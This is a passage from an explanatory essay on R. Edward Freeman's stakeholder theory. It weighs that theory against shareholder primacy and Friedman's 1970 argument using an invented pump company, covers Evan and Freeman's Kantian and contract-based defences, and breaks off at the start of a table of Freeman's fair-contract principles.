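# Freeman's Stakeholder Theory and the Critique of Shareholder Ownership

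## Companies, shareholders and the view Freeman opposed

Stakeholder theory is a view about what companies are for and what their managers owe to others. Its best-known defender, the American philosopher R. Edward Freeman, has argued since the 1980s that managers should run a company for everyone with a stake in it, including workers, customers, suppliers, lenders and local communities as well as shareholders. He opposed shareholder primacy, the view that directors should run a company for the benefit of its shareholders, within the law. Defenders of shareholder primacy often justify it by saying that the shareholders own the company.

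The dispute predates Freeman. In *Friedman’s Principle, 50 years Later*, the economist Zingales traces it to the early 1930s, when Adolf Berle and E. Merrick Dodd argued opposing sides in the *Harvard Law Review*. He counts a 1970 magazine essay by the economist Milton Friedman as a milestone. Much of the argument is about what a company is in law, what its shareholders hold and who makes its decisions.

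### What a company is

A company is a legal person, so it can own things, owe money and go to court in its own name. *Foundations of Corporate Law* (Armour, Hansmann and colleagues, 2017) lists five features that almost all large firms in market economies share: legal personality, limited liability, transferable shares, management by a board, and ownership by investors (in a special sense that matters later).

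Alder Pumps, an invented company, makes water pumps in a small town. Its founders registered it in Delaware, a US state whose company law governs many American firms wherever their factories are. Alder sold one million shares at $10 each and borrowed $5 million from a bank. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a company can hold property, make contracts and borrow, so Alder itself owns the factory and owes the bank the $5 million. A machinist who takes a job there signs a contract with Alder, not with the shareholders.

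This keeps the company's property separate from its shareholders' property. A woman who holds a tenth of Alder's shares cannot take a tenth of the machines from its factory. If she goes bankrupt, her personal creditors cannot take them either, though they may claim her shares. As Armour and colleagues explain, the rule stops one shareholder, or one shareholder's creditors, from breaking up a working business.

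Limited liability protects shareholders' own property from the company's creditors. Shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but under the Delaware Code they do not owe the company's debts unless the charter (the company's founding document) makes them liable or they become liable through their own conduct. Suppose Alder fails, owing the bank $5 million and its suppliers $1 million, and its assets fetch only $4 million. The shareholders lose their whole $10 million. The bank and the suppliers are $2 million short and cannot recover it from the shareholders' savings or houses.

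Investors value limited liability because a cap on losses lets them spread their money over many companies without watching each one closely. Lenders can charge more to cover the risk it creates for them. A stranger whose house floods because of a company's faulty pump had no chance to set terms beforehand, and Armour and colleagues doubt that limited liability toward such victims is socially valuable.

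### Who gets paid and who decides

In an ordinary year customers pay Alder $20 million for pumps. After $500,000 in tax on its profit, the rest divides as follows.

| Group | What it provides | What it receives in the year | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | $20 million | Pumps | Whether to buy |
| Suppliers | Steel, motors, power | $9 million | Whether to sell, and on what terms |
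| Workers and managers | Their labor | $8 million | Whether to take the job; managers also run daily business |
| Bank | A $5 million loan | $300,000 in interest | Whether to lend, and on what conditions |
| Town | Roads, water, schools | $200,000 in local tax | Local taxes and rules |
| Shareholders | $10 million, paid once | A claim on the $2 million left over | Who sits on the board, and a few major transactions |

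A contract or a tax law fixes what most of these groups receive. The shareholders hold the residual claim, which entitles them to whatever remains after everyone with a fixed claim has been paid, and that amount varies widely. If pump prices fall by 10 percent while costs stay the same, and the profit tax falls in proportion, the $2 million shrinks to $400,000. If prices rise by 10 percent, it grows to $3.6 million. The suppliers, the workers and the bank receive the same amount in all three cases, as long as Alder stays in business and keeps dealing with them. If Alder closed, the machinist would lose his job and the town would lose an employer, though neither chose that risk by buying a share.

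A residual claim does not entitle shareholders to immediate payment. Under the Delaware Code, directors "may" declare dividends, but only out of surplus (roughly, the value of the company's assets minus its debts and stated capital) or, if there is none, out of recent profits. Alder's board might pay out 80 cents a share and spend the other $1.2 million on a new machine. Someone with 1,000 shares would then receive $800 and could not demand the full $2,000. She can sell her shares because they are her personal property, at a price that depends on what buyers expect Alder to earn.

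She can also vote. Each share normally carries one vote, though a charter may create shares with limited votes or none. Shareholders elect the directors at the annual meeting, and Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 211* describes this election as their biggest influence on the business. Under the Delaware Code, holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually also remove directors, with or without cause. In large German companies, by contrast, workers' representatives fill half the seats on the supervisory board.

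The board decides nearly everything else. Under the same Delaware law, it manages the business or directs its management. It appoints the senior managers, approves their larger plans and checks their work, and the managers carry the plans out. If Alder's shareholders dislike the new machine, they cannot order the board to cancel it, but they can elect other directors or sell their shares. Open Casebook's *Board of Directors* rejects the popular picture in which shareholders own and run the business, stating that "they do not." Companies can adjust this division of power through the charter, or through a contract that requires certain shareholders' approval for particular steps.

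Directors control so much of other people's money that they owe a fiduciary duty, which is a duty to act loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit. An Alder director is disloyal if she secretly steers the steel contract to her brother's firm at an inflated price, and careless if she approves a factory purchase without looking at the figures. Delaware treats disloyalty as more serious. It lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes the duties as running "to the corporation and its stockholders". That wording includes two beneficiaries, so courts have had to decide what happens when their interests seem to conflict.

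### Friedman's argument

Most later critics of shareholder primacy have targeted *A Friedman doctrine* (Friedman, 1970), an essay published in the *New York Times Magazine* on September 13, 1970. Executives of the time often said that business had a social conscience and a responsibility to provide jobs, end discrimination and reduce pollution. Friedman replied that only people can have responsibilities, so anyone who speaks of the responsibilities of business has to say which people owe what to whom. His own answer can be reduced to five premises and a conclusion.

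1. The shareholders own the company. (Ownership)
2. An executive is the owners' employee and agent, someone who acts for them, and so must run the business as they wish. (Agency)
3. Owners generally want as much money as possible, within the law and ethical custom. (A factual claim about what owners want)
4. An executive who pursues a social aim at the expense of the owners' interests spends other people's money: the shareholders' if returns fall, the customers' if prices rise, the workers' if wages fall. (Ownership again, but no longer only the shareholders')
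5. To take people's money and choose a public use for it is in effect to tax and to govern, which requires a political mandate that executives do not have. (Political legitimacy)
6. So an executive, acting as an executive, should seek profit within the rules and leave social aims to governments and to individuals spending their own money.

Suppose Alder's chief executive wants to install a filter that would cost $400,000 a year and make the river cleaner than the law requires. On Friedman's account, she is taxing some mixture of shareholders, customers and workers $400,000 and deciding how to spend it, though nobody elected her to do either. Friedman also argued that skill at running a business, such as making and selling pumps, does not make someone an expert on public problems (his own example was inflation), and that if an executive sacrifices profit, shareholders may dismiss her and customers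 may go elsewhere.

Friedman objects to less in this essay than its reputation suggests. Elrick and Thies point out that the famous wording, that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits, appears only once in his writings, as the essay's headline. The fuller sentence, from his 1962 book *Capitalism and Freedom*, requires business to stay within "the rules of the game" and to compete without deception or fraud. Friedman also did not object to a sole proprietor who gives up profit for a cause, since the money is his own, or to a company whose founders set it up to run a hospital or a school. He would let Alder's chief executive buy the river filter if it would help the company recruit good workers and so pay for itself, and would object only to her calling the purchase social responsibility.

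Friedman's mention of ethical custom could permit more than he seems to have wanted. If people in Alder's town and in the trade take it for granted that a decent manufacturer cleans up beyond the legal minimum, then the filter falls within the limits he set. He did not say how to tell a custom that binds executives from a social aim that they may not pursue, and much of the disagreement with Freeman could be about that distinction.

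The premise about taxation is the most original part of the essay. It does not depend on shareholders owning the company, because it also covers customers' and workers' money. But it is weaker than it looks, because people must pay a tax, whereas Alder's customers can buy another pump, and Friedman himself warned that they might desert. The comparison fits shareholders better. They can sell their shares, but if buyers already expect lower profits, the price will have dropped and the seller bears the loss. Even so, the charge that the executive is spending the shareholders' money holds only if they had a right to that money before the board declared any dividend, so it still depends on a claim about ownership.

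Friedman's objection to activist shareholders is harder to reconcile with his view that executives must follow the owners' wishes. On that view, a majority of owners who want the company to help clean up a river should be able to require it. He objected that such campaigns, including one then under way at General Motors, make other shareholders contribute against their will. But a majority also binds the minority whenever it elects a board. Friedman needs another reason to treat social aims differently, perhaps that people buy shares on the understanding that the company will pursue profit. That argument would rest on what shareholders agreed to, and their ownership would add little support.

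### The ownership argument

Many people who have never read Friedman hold a simpler version, without the points about taxation and expertise:

1. Shareholders own the company.
2. Owners may have their property run for their own benefit.
3. Therefore directors must run the company for the benefit of its shareholders.

Each step can be questioned separately. In law, Alder owns the factory and the shareholders own shares in Alder, so the first premise is less straightforward as a statement of law than it sounds. Legal scholars do call shareholders owners, but not always in the everyday sense. Armour and colleagues use the word for the group entitled to control the firm's assets, and they treat ownership of a firm as the right to control it together with the right to receive its net earnings. Someone who relies on the first premise has to show that these rights, as shareholders actually hold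 them, amount to the kind of ownership that carries moral weight.

The second premise is about property in general, and it only permits owners to use their property for profit. A woman who owns a field may have it farmed for her own profit, but she may not poison her neighbor's well in the process. She may also let the village use it for free. So even if shareholders own Alder outright, their ownership doesn't settle how far an owner's freedom extends when other people depend on the property.

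The premises also do not establish the conclusion, because owners may be allowed to have something done for them without any particular person having a duty to do it. A gardener has a duty to work in someone's garden because he agreed to, whereas a passer-by has no such duty. To show that directors have a duty to shareholders, the argument needs a link between them, and Friedman provided one by calling executives the owners' agents. Lawyers sometimes speak the same way. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a guide for legal practitioners, describes directors as agents for the stockholders just after explaining that directors, not stockholders, manage the company. But an agent in the strict sense takes instructions from the person she acts for, and Alder's directors do not take instructions from its shareholders.

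A defender of shareholder primacy could drop the ownership argument and still defend shareholder primacy on other grounds. Armour and colleagues think the sensible case for shareholder value treats it as a means to the welfare of society as a whole. Workers, lenders and customers will generally deal with a company only if they expect to gain from it. Shareholders receive what is left, so they have a financial interest in dealings that benefit everyone involved. Armour and colleagues say that reasonable people differ on how often this happens in practice, which is an empirical question.

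## Who counts as a stakeholder and what managers should do about them

The word "stakeholder" entered management writing in 1963, in an internal memorandum at the Stanford Research Institute, a Californian research organization now called SRI International. Its planners used the word for "those groups without whose support the organization would cease to exist", and they listed shareholders, employees, customers, suppliers, lenders and society. They meant it to widen "stockholder", since managers were usually thought to answer to stockholders alone. They argued that an executive who doesn't know what these groups need will set objectives that the groups won't support, and the company may not survive.

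Freeman (1984), in *Strategic Management*, credited the idea to SRI after visiting the institute and reading its files from the period. He came to the subject as a philosopher on the research staff of the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. As Freeman (2004) recalls in *The Stakeholder Approach Revisited*, the telephone company AT&T asked his group for a course to help its future leaders deal with the world outside the company. He and a colleague, James Emshoff, built the course around stakeholders in 1977 and 1978, and the book grew out of it. He expected strategy professors to read the book, and was surprised that most of his academic readers taught business ethics and social responsibility.

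Igor Ansoff, a planning theorist whose work at the aircraft maker Lockheed had helped start the idea, had already criticized it. In 1965 he took stakeholder theory to mean that a company should set its objectives by balancing the conflicting claims of managers, workers, shareholders and suppliers. He preferred to give the company an economic objective and treat social aims as limits on how it pursued that objective. Freeman thought this missed SRI's point, that a company needs certain groups' support to survive, whatever its objective.

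### The wide and the narrow definition

Freeman and Reed (1983), in *Stockholders and Stakeholders*, defined "stakeholder" in two ways. In the narrow sense, which is close to SRI's, a stakeholder is an identifiable group or individual on whom the organization depends for its survival. In the wide sense, a stakeholder is anyone who can affect, or is affected by, the achievement of the organization's objectives. Freeman adopted the wide sense in his 1984 book, and most later writers have started from it.

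Alder Pumps can serve as a test of both.

| Group | Narrow sense | Wide sense |
|---|---|---|
| The bank that lent Alder $5 million | Yes, if Alder could not carry on without the loan | Yes |
| A rival pump maker | No | Yes, because it can take Alder's customers |
| A terrorist group | No | Yes, if it can disrupt Alder's business |
| People born in 2100 | No | Apparently, if Alder's waste will still be in the river |

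The narrow sense makes the bank's status depend on Alder's finances. Freeman raised this problem with SRI's list when he asked whether a company without debts needs lenders to survive. If Alder could easily borrow elsewhere, or had enough cash to repay the loan, the bank would stop being a stakeholder, even though Alder still owed it $5 million. That is strange if a stake is something a person has at risk. Eric Rhenman, a Swedish organization theorist who used the word "stakeholder" in the 1960s, had required that the group and the company depend on each other. Freeman objected that this could leave out governments and hostile groups.

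Freeman and Reed count competitors as stakeholders in the wide sense. The slogan usually attached to Freeman is that managers should run a company for its stakeholders. If "stakeholder" has the wide sense there too, Alder's managers should run the company partly for the benefit of the rival that is trying to take its customers, which nobody thinks. So either some stakeholders have no claim on the company, or the slogan needs a narrower word.

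In 1984 Freeman took the first approach. He wrote that some companies must count terrorist groups as stakeholders, unsavory as that is, because a manager needs a strategy for anyone who can seriously disrupt the business. To include them, he separated two meanings of "legitimate". A group is legitimate in the weaker sense if it is worth a manager's time and money to deal with it, whether or not its demands are proper. He set aside the further question of whether a group has a rightful claim to some of the company's resources. His wide definition therefore identified the people to think about, but did not settle what Alder owed any of them.

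Freeman's practical purpose strongly shaped his definition of a stakeholder, as the case of people born in 2100 shows. Alder's waste may affect them, so the wording seems to include them, though Freeman and Reed's requirement that a group be "identifiable" leaves some doubt. But Freeman included people whom a company merely affects because they may later affect the company. He wrote that groups with no influence on a firm twenty years earlier had since gained it, largely because the firm had ignored its effects on them. In his 2004 account, he says that managers should worry about a group that could affect the firm "(or be affected by it, and reciprocate)". People not yet born can't reciprocate, but an environmental group may act for them, in which case Alder has a reason to deal with that group. Anyone who thinks that Alder owes something to future people directly needs a moral reason, which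 the 1984 book does not provide.

### The method of the 1984 book

Freeman wanted managers to examine their dealings with stakeholders at three levels, which he called rational, process and transactional. At the rational level, managers work out who the stakeholders are and what each has at stake. At the process level, they check whether the company's routines for planning, budgeting and review take account of those stakeholders. At the transactional level, they look at the actual dealings, including who meets whom, what people offer and how they behave. On Freeman's account, a company manages its stakeholders well when the three levels fit together.

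Suppose Alder's managers want to close the factory and make the pumps 400 miles away, which would save $1 million a year and put 100 people out of work.

A first map would show workers, customers, suppliers, the bank, the town and the shareholders. Freeman thought that most companies stopped there, which was too early. These categories are too general, because any action affecting Alder would come from a specific group, such as a particular committee of the state legislature rather than "government" as a whole. So the managers replace each category with names, such as the machinists' union, the town council, the foundry that sells most of its castings to Alder, and the water utility that buys a third of Alder's pumps. Next to each name they write what that group stands to gain or lose. The union's members may lose their wages, the council $200,000 a year in tax, and the foundry most of its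 business. The utility wants no gap in deliveries, and the shareholders hope for a larger profit.

The managers then ask what each group can do. Freeman and Reed sorted power into three kinds: voting power, as shareholders have when they elect directors; economic power, as customers have when they buy elsewhere; and political power, as campaigners have when they get a law changed. They observed that textbook management gives each group only one kind, so managers treat a union only as a party to a wage bargain. Freeman gave the example of a company that sees its union as a "purely economic entity" and may be taken aback when the union has a bill introduced to prevent a plant closing. People also belong to more than one group. An Alder machinist may own shares through his pension fund, vote in town elections and drink from the river, and he may want different things in each role.

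A good stakeholder map is useless unless the company uses it in its routine planning. Freeman reviewed several planning methods that large companies then used and found each too narrow. In a strategic review, for example, the head of a division reports to senior executives, who judge her along with the division's results. She wants to look good, so she has little reason to mention an angry union. When Freeman taught his approach to division managers, they wished their bosses were there to hear it, and when he taught the bosses, they wished their division managers had come. At Alder, the operations manager earns a bonus for cutting the cost of each pump, so her proposal for the closure accounts for freight but leaves out the foundry and the union. Freeman's modest remedy was to keep the existing planning cycle and add questions to it, such as whether the budget includes money for dealing with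 stakeholders and what the plan assumes each will do. He also wanted the people who already deal with outside groups, such as the manager who bargains with the union, to help make the plan.

Careful planning may still end in a failed negotiation. New England Telephone used the stakeholder approach when it decided to charge Massachusetts customers for directory assistance. Freeman, who worked on the case, thought the analysis and planning were sound, but the company handled its own union and the state legislature badly. The union got the legislature to pass a bill against the charge. The company persuaded the governor to veto the bill, but the legislature overrode him, and Freeman put the cost to the company's customers at $20 million. Alder could repeat the mistake by announcing the closure in the newspaper. It could instead go to the union before the board decides, share its figures, and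 offer a year's notice, places at the new site and severance pay. It might then learn that changing shifts would save half the money without a closure.

Freeman used the prisoner's dilemma to explain why companies and their critics tend to fight. In this game, each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if both refuse. If either Alder or the union negotiates in good faith while the other fights, the one that fights wins outright. So both fight, pay their lawyers and live with whatever a court or legislature imposes. Freeman pointed out that a company and its critics, unlike the prisoners, can talk and sign binding agreements. He concluded that companies should adopt negotiation voluntarily, and he considered any solution imposed by a court or an agency a failure of management.

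Freeman's account of the problem is better than his remedy. A company that commits to negotiating whatever the other side does risks the worst result in the game, and only an agreement that both sides can enforce, or the prospect of dealing with each other again, removes that risk. A closure is a hard case because the two sides may never deal with each other again. Freeman did not claim that every dispute has this form. For example, if Alder gains more from leaving than the union could ever cost it, Alder has no selfish reason to bargain.

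The same weakness appears if the machinists have no union and no allies in the legislature. They still belong on the map, because the closure affects them. But Freeman told managers to be willing, in practice, to ignore groups with little or no impact on the company at the time, and nothing else in the method obliges Alder to spend money on people who cannot harm it. Freeman wrote that "if you want to manage effectively", you must take stakeholders into account, and he was more certain of that than of any unconditional "ought". In a note to their article, Freeman and Reed saw no need to appeal to altruism or social responsibility because, they argued, a company meets its obligations to shareholders over the long term only by managing stakeholders properly. Friedman, who would have let Alder buy a river filter that paid for itself, had little reason to object to that. Freeman also wrote in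 1984 that a company should try to satisfy as many stakeholders as possible, which sounds like an aim in its own right, but he had not yet argued for it on moral grounds.

### Three kinds of claim

By the mid-1990s, writers were using "stakeholder theory" to mean several different things and defending it with arguments that did not match. Donaldson and Preston (1995), in *The Stakeholder Theory of the Corporation*, sorted the claims into three types, each needing different evidence and arguments. Descriptive claims are about what companies do, instrumental claims are about the results of doing it, and normative claims are about what companies should do.

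For the closure, the descriptive claim might be that most manufacturers consult their workers before they shut a plant, which a survey could confirm. The instrumental claim might be that manufacturers who consult their workers end up with higher profits than those who don't. To support that, a researcher would have to compare similar firms and rule out the possibility that profitable firms consult more because they can afford to. The normative claim is that Alder ought to consult its machinists. A survey of other firms can't establish this, because most firms may be behaving badly.

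Evidence that consulting raises profits does not establish that Alder owes its machinists a hearing either, at least without a further premise. It gives Alder a reason to consult them if Alder wants profit, but that reason disappears when consulting loses money. Someone who believes the machinists have a right to a hearing thinks they have it even then. Conversely, a proof that Alder owes its workers a hearing would not show that hearings raise profits or that many firms hold them. Defenders of stakeholder theory sometimes move from "it pays" to "it is right" without noticing, and critics make the same mistake when they treat a poor financial result as refuting a moral claim.

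Donaldson and Preston held that the normative part was the foundation, and supported this partly with an argument about property rights. TheorizeIt's *Stakeholder theory*, an online guide to research theories, summarizes their position as the view that all stakeholders' interests have value in themselves. The 1984 book, by contrast, counts a terrorist group as a stakeholder because it is dangerous. Their view therefore requires a narrower definition of a stakeholder, because few people would say that a terrorist group's interest in wrecking a factory has value in itself.

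Freeman was unimpressed by the division. He wrote in 2004 that he had never been interested in whether he was describing companies, prescribing to them or predicting their results: "I thought I was doing all three", as he believed any good theory should. Following the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, he doubted that anyone can separate theory from evidence. He is right that one book can make all three kinds of claim, and that they may support one another. If a supposed duty ruined every firm that honored it, for example, that would be a reason to doubt it was a duty. But Donaldson and Preston's point still holds, because a reader who accepts one of the claims may reasonably ask for a separate reason to accept the next.

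### If everyone is a stakeholder

Alder's pumps irrigate farms that feed cities, and the metal in the pumps comes from mines on another continent. If "affects" is read broadly, nearly everyone alive has a stake in Alder, and critics have complained that the term is useless if it applies to everyone. Freeman quotes two sympathetic theorists, Robert Phillips and Joel Reichart, who called it a "glaring shortcoming" that the theory often provides no way to distinguish stakeholders from anyone else.

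In *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (1997), Mitchell, Agle and Wood proposed keeping the definition of a stakeholder broad and ranking stakeholders by three attributes. A group has power if it can get the company to do something it would not otherwise do. It has legitimacy if people generally regard its claim as proper. Its claim has urgency if the matter is time-sensitive and important to the group. A group with none of these attributes is not a stakeholder, and the more of them managers believe a group has, the more attention they will give it.

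The three attributes can combine in seven ways, and Mitchell, Agle and Wood named each combination. Alder's bank has all three in the week the loan falls due, which makes it a "definitive" stakeholder. A terrorist group that has made a threat has power and urgency but not legitimacy, so it is "dangerous". The rival has power over Alder's sales but usually no claim to press, so managers watch it but do not bargain with it. Machinists without a union have a legitimate and urgent claim but no power. They are "dependent" because they need someone stronger, such as the town council or a newspaper, to take up their cause. If they form a union or the legislature takes an interest, they become definitive. People born in 2100 have at most a legitimate claim, and a busy manager will put it off.

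Mitchell and colleagues' test is a plausible account of whom managers notice, and researchers can check it by asking executives how they rank the groups they deal with. It is a poor guide to whom managers ought to serve, because it counts power in a group's favor. Unionizing gives the machinists more power, but their claim to fair treatment is just as good beforehand. A manager who used the test as a moral guide would give most to the groups that could do the company most harm. Only legitimacy and the part of urgency that concerns how much a group stands to lose bear directly on what Alder owes, and Mitchell and colleagues did not set out to say when a claim deserves to be called legitimate.

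The complaint that the definition is too broad is therefore half right. A manager listing the people to consider before closing a factory should make the list long, because adding a name takes a few minutes and leaving one out may create an opponent. Freeman describes a consumer group that opposed a utility's rate change only because the utility had not informed it beforehand. The wide definition works well for this purpose, and the manager can cross names off later. But the same list can't settle who should share in the company's gains or choose its directors. It includes rivals and terrorists, so a group's presence on it doesn't show that the group is entitled to either.

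### What Freeman and later theorists changed

Twenty years after the book, Freeman still thought most of its logic sound but found six weaknesses in it. The book used too much planners' and consultants' jargon. It was so analytical that the management scholar Henry Mintzberg could think Freeman believed an accurate enough stakeholder map would remove uncertainty. Freeman had tried to write for both executives and academics and served neither well. He had underestimated the importance of purpose, values and ethics. He had said almost nothing about what capitalism as a whole would look like if people understood business as creating value for stakeholders. His attempts to fill that gap with the sociologist William Evan had taken a Kantian turn that he had since "gladly forsaken". Finally, he had worried too much about structure, and he now thought his plans for reorganizing companies' departments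 around stakeholders were misguided.

Freeman's advice about purpose changes the most between his 1984 book and the successor he was planning in 2004. In 1984 he told companies to decide what they stood for but left the answer open, so a firm could follow the whole method and stand only for its shareholders' returns. In the successor, he and his co-authors planned to ask how a firm makes each stakeholder better off and what it is doing to improve any trade-offs between them. A company can't answer those questions just by anticipating trouble.

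Freeman also complained that stakeholders were misread as critics and outsiders, when the word covers customers and workers first of all. Another misreading was that shareholders are in conflict with stakeholders. He replied that shareholders are stakeholders, and that all these interests must move in the same general direction over time. Calling shareholders stakeholders is a matter of definition and does not reduce any conflict. His second point may hold for a business that carries on with the same people, but it is harder to apply to the 100 workers who lose their jobs when Alder's factory shuts, because they will not be there when the savings arrive. Alder would have to compensate them when the factory shuts, and Freeman's principle that managers should balance interests over time does not determine how much.

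Freeman also thought it was a misreading to expect stakeholder theory to produce a single new theory of the firm to replace the one built on shareholders, though he admitted that some of his own papers seemed to attempt this. He had come to regard stakeholder theory as a "genre", a set of related accounts of how different companies can make money and satisfy the people they depend on. Bridoux and Stoelhorst (2022), in *Stakeholder theory, strategy, and organization*, agree that it is not one theory with a settled set of mechanisms and limits. Because a test can only count against a particular version, stakeholder theory as a whole is hard to refute, which is a drawback as well as a convenience.

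Bridoux and Stoelhorst describe how strategy scholars, who had mostly ignored Freeman's book in favor of economic models, took up stakeholder theory in the years before 2022. Many of these scholars work on the instrumental claim that treating stakeholders fairly improves a company's performance. The studies they review generally find that companies with a stakeholder orientation do better on financial results, survival and innovation. One exception is a study that found employees of such companies searched less far afield for new ideas. Other researchers explain why fair treatment might improve performance by drawing on experiments in which people care about fairness and return good or bad treatment, sometimes even when doing so leaves them worse off. If Alder treats its departing machinists badly, workers at the new site may hear of it and put in less effort.

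Older strategy models treated the firm as a single person pursuing profit, which gave scholars no way to ask how the people inside and around it divide what they jointly produce. Another group of scholars instead treats the firm as a coalition whose members contribute to a common product, and asks which of them should have a say in decisions or a claim on the proceeds. Bridoux and Stoelhorst report that the usual answer is those who make firm-specific investments, meaning money, skill or effort that would be worth much less anywhere else. A machinist who has spent fifteen years learning to repair Alder's own casting machines has made such an investment. Alder can then hold down his pay, because no other employer will reward him for the skill, but a vote or a share of the profits would protect him. Without that protection, workers who foresee the problem will not bother to learn the skill.

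This test is much narrower than Freeman's. It leaves out the terrorist group and the rival, and usually a bank that could lend elsewhere on similar terms. It also leaves out people who are harmed by a company but contributed nothing to it, such as the owner of a house flooded by a faulty pump, or people living beside the river in 2100. Bridoux and Stoelhorst cite scholars who have noticed a related difficulty, which is that the people who would gain most from responsible innovation may have put little or nothing into the firm.

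## The moral arguments for stakeholder claims and Freeman's proposals for the board

The 1984 book gave Alder Pumps no reason to spend money on machinists who lack the power to hurt it. Freeman and William Evan tried to supply one in an essay, *A Stakeholder Theory of the Modern Corporation*, subtitled "Kantian Capitalism". The philosopher Norman Bowie published it in a business ethics textbook he edited with Tom Beauchamp. Bowie recalls in *A Kantian Theory of Capitalism* (1998) that the essay first appeared in the second edition, in 1983, and then in every later one. Critics usually quote the 1988 version.

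### Kantian capitalism

Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, held that we must never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end. People can choose their own aims and reason about them, which gives them a worth that a tool lacks. Evan and Freeman applied this principle to companies.

1. Every person has a right to be treated as an end, and not merely as a means to other people's aims.
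2. A company's decisions substantially affect its workers, customers, suppliers and neighbors as well as its shareholders.
3. Managers who care about these people only so far as they add to shareholders' returns treat them merely as means.
4. To treat people as ends, a company must let them take part in decisions that substantially affect them.
5. So each stakeholder group has a claim to take part in such decisions, and managers must run the company for the benefit of all the groups.

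Evan and Freeman drew two principles from this. Their principle of corporate legitimacy requires managers to run the company for the benefit of its customers, suppliers, owners, employees and local communities, to protect these groups' rights, and to let them take part "in some sense" in decisions that substantially affect their welfare. Their stakeholder fiduciary principle makes managers the agents of all these groups. It also gives managers a duty to the company, because each group's long-term stake depends on its survival. Their list of stakeholders omits rivals and terrorist groups, which the 1984 definition included.

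Evan and Freeman also wanted each of the five stakeholder groups to have representatives on the board. One further director, whom they called the "metaphysical director", would speak for the company itself.

Suppose Alder had such a board, with one seat for each group and one for the company, when its managers proposed moving the factory. The workers' and town's directors would vote against the move, and so would the suppliers' director if she came from the local foundry. The shareholders' and customers' directors might vote for it, but the proposal would lack a majority however the company's director voted. If the suppliers had instead elected a steel merchant with a depot near the new site, and he voted for the move, the company's director would have the deciding vote. The outcome would therefore depend on which supplier held the seat, which seems unrelated to respect for the machinists.

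Evan and Freeman supported their moral argument with a legal argument and an economic one. American courts and legislatures had already limited what managers may do for shareholders. Buyers had once borne most of the risk of a defective product, but product liability law had shifted much of that risk to sellers. Other laws required employers to bargain with unions and forbade certain kinds of discrimination and pollution. Evan and Freeman concluded that managers could no longer legally pursue shareholders' interests at everyone else's expense.

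Their economic argument was that the pursuit of profit doesn't reliably benefit everyone. It fails when a company has a monopoly or when there are externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. Suppose Alder's waste costs farmers downstream $600,000 a year, and a filter that would prevent this damage costs $400,000 a year. Alder's shareholders gain by leaving the filter out, but people as a whole lose $200,000 a year.

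Some critics have rightly called this reasoning invalid. A driver must stop at red lights, but she isn't driving for the benefit of pedestrians. Similarly, someone can support every law against pollution, monopoly and discrimination and still think that a company that obeys them should be run for its shareholders. The economic argument also gives little support to a stakeholder board. If the farmers live in another county, they have no seat on Alder's board. A tax of $600,000 a year on the waste would get the filter installed no matter who elected the directors. The two arguments do refute the cruder view that shareholders' interests justify anything, but Friedman had already accepted that executives must obey the law.

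### Whether respect for persons requires a vote

Kant's principle forbids using people merely as a means, so it allows ordinary exchange. Alder uses the machinist to make pumps and he uses Alder to pay his rent, but neither wrongs the other. Kant's example of a wrong is a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he won't keep. The lender can't agree to what the borrower is really doing, because the plan works only if she doesn't know about it. Alder's managers would use the machinists in this way if they promised five more years of work to stop people leaving, while planning to close the factory after one. They could avoid that wrong by telling the truth, without giving anyone a vote.

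But honesty alone seems too little. Suppose Alder announces on Friday, truthfully and within the terms of everyone's contract, that the factory will close on Monday. A machinist who has just bought a house nearby could fairly complain that the managers acted as if his plans did not matter. Kant also thought we have some duty to help others pursue their aims, though he left people latitude in how and how much to help. So respect plausibly requires Alder to give the machinists notice, hear them before it decides, explain its reasons and bear some of their costs. This is a duty of care, which a board elected entirely by shareholders could fulfill.

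Evan and Freeman's fourth premise goes further, and as a general principle it is false. If the water utility stopped buying Alder's pumps, many machinists might lose their jobs, but nobody thinks they are entitled to vote on what the utility buys. Evan and Freeman would need to explain why Alder's decisions are different. The best answer is probably that Alder gives the machinists orders every day, whereas the utility does not. That is a serious reason to give workers a say at work, but it does not extend to customers and suppliers, because Alder does not command them.

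Giving a group a seat on the board also doesn't guarantee each member the protection that Kant's principle demands. If the workers' director accepts a plan that saves eighty jobs and ends twenty, most workers may welcome the decision, but the twenty who lose their jobs can still ask whether anyone treated them as ends.

Langtry asks the more basic question of what stakeholder theory adds. In *Stakeholders and the Moral Responsibilities of Business* (1994), he distinguishes it from "pure" and "tinged" stockholder theories. On a tinged theory, managers run the company for its shareholders but must also respect moral limits that go beyond the law. Such a manager could give the machinists a year's notice, pay for their retraining and refuse to lie to them, while still regarding the shareholders' return as the purpose of the business. Langtry concludes that Evan and Freeman did not adequately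 support the claims that distinguish their theory from tinged stockholder theory.

I think his objection succeeds against the Kantian argument.

A ban on using people merely as means limits how managers may pursue a goal, but it doesn't determine whom the goal should benefit. Someone who believes the machinists' welfare is part of Alder's purpose needs a further reason.

Evan and Freeman had such an argument, though it owes little to Kant. As Francés reconstructs it in *Capitalismo kantiano y el modelo stakeholder*, if managers use people purely for profit, those people may use the company purely for their own ends, and in time nobody can create lasting value. If Alder cares about the machinists only as a source of profit, they have no reason to stay late when an order is due. But this is a prediction about cooperation, and it could be wrong, since machinists with no other job to go to may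 stay late anyway.

Bowie agreed that the essay was incomplete and set out to finish the project himself. He thought a full Kantian theory of the company had to cover the work people do there as well as stakeholder relations. On his reading of Kant, a good job must pay a living wage, because people need independence, but a living wage isn't enough. He also wanted people affected by a firm's rules to take part in making them. That makes the moral case for a say strongest for employees, who spend their days under those rules. Bowie conceded that fair procedures settle a dispute only if the parties care more about a fair process than about getting the answer they think right, and he saw no solution to this problem.

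### Rules that stakeholders would choose behind a veil of ignorance

Freeman next tried to derive stakeholders' claims from a contract. He borrowed a thought experiment from the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. Behind this "veil of ignorance," nobody can favor the rich, for example, because anyone might turn out to be poor. Freeman asked what rules people would choose for a company if they did not know whether they would be its workers, customers, suppliers, financiers or neighbors. In 1994 he answered with six principles, which he called a doctrine of fair contracts.

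| Principle | What it requires | What it might mean at Alder |
|---|---|---|
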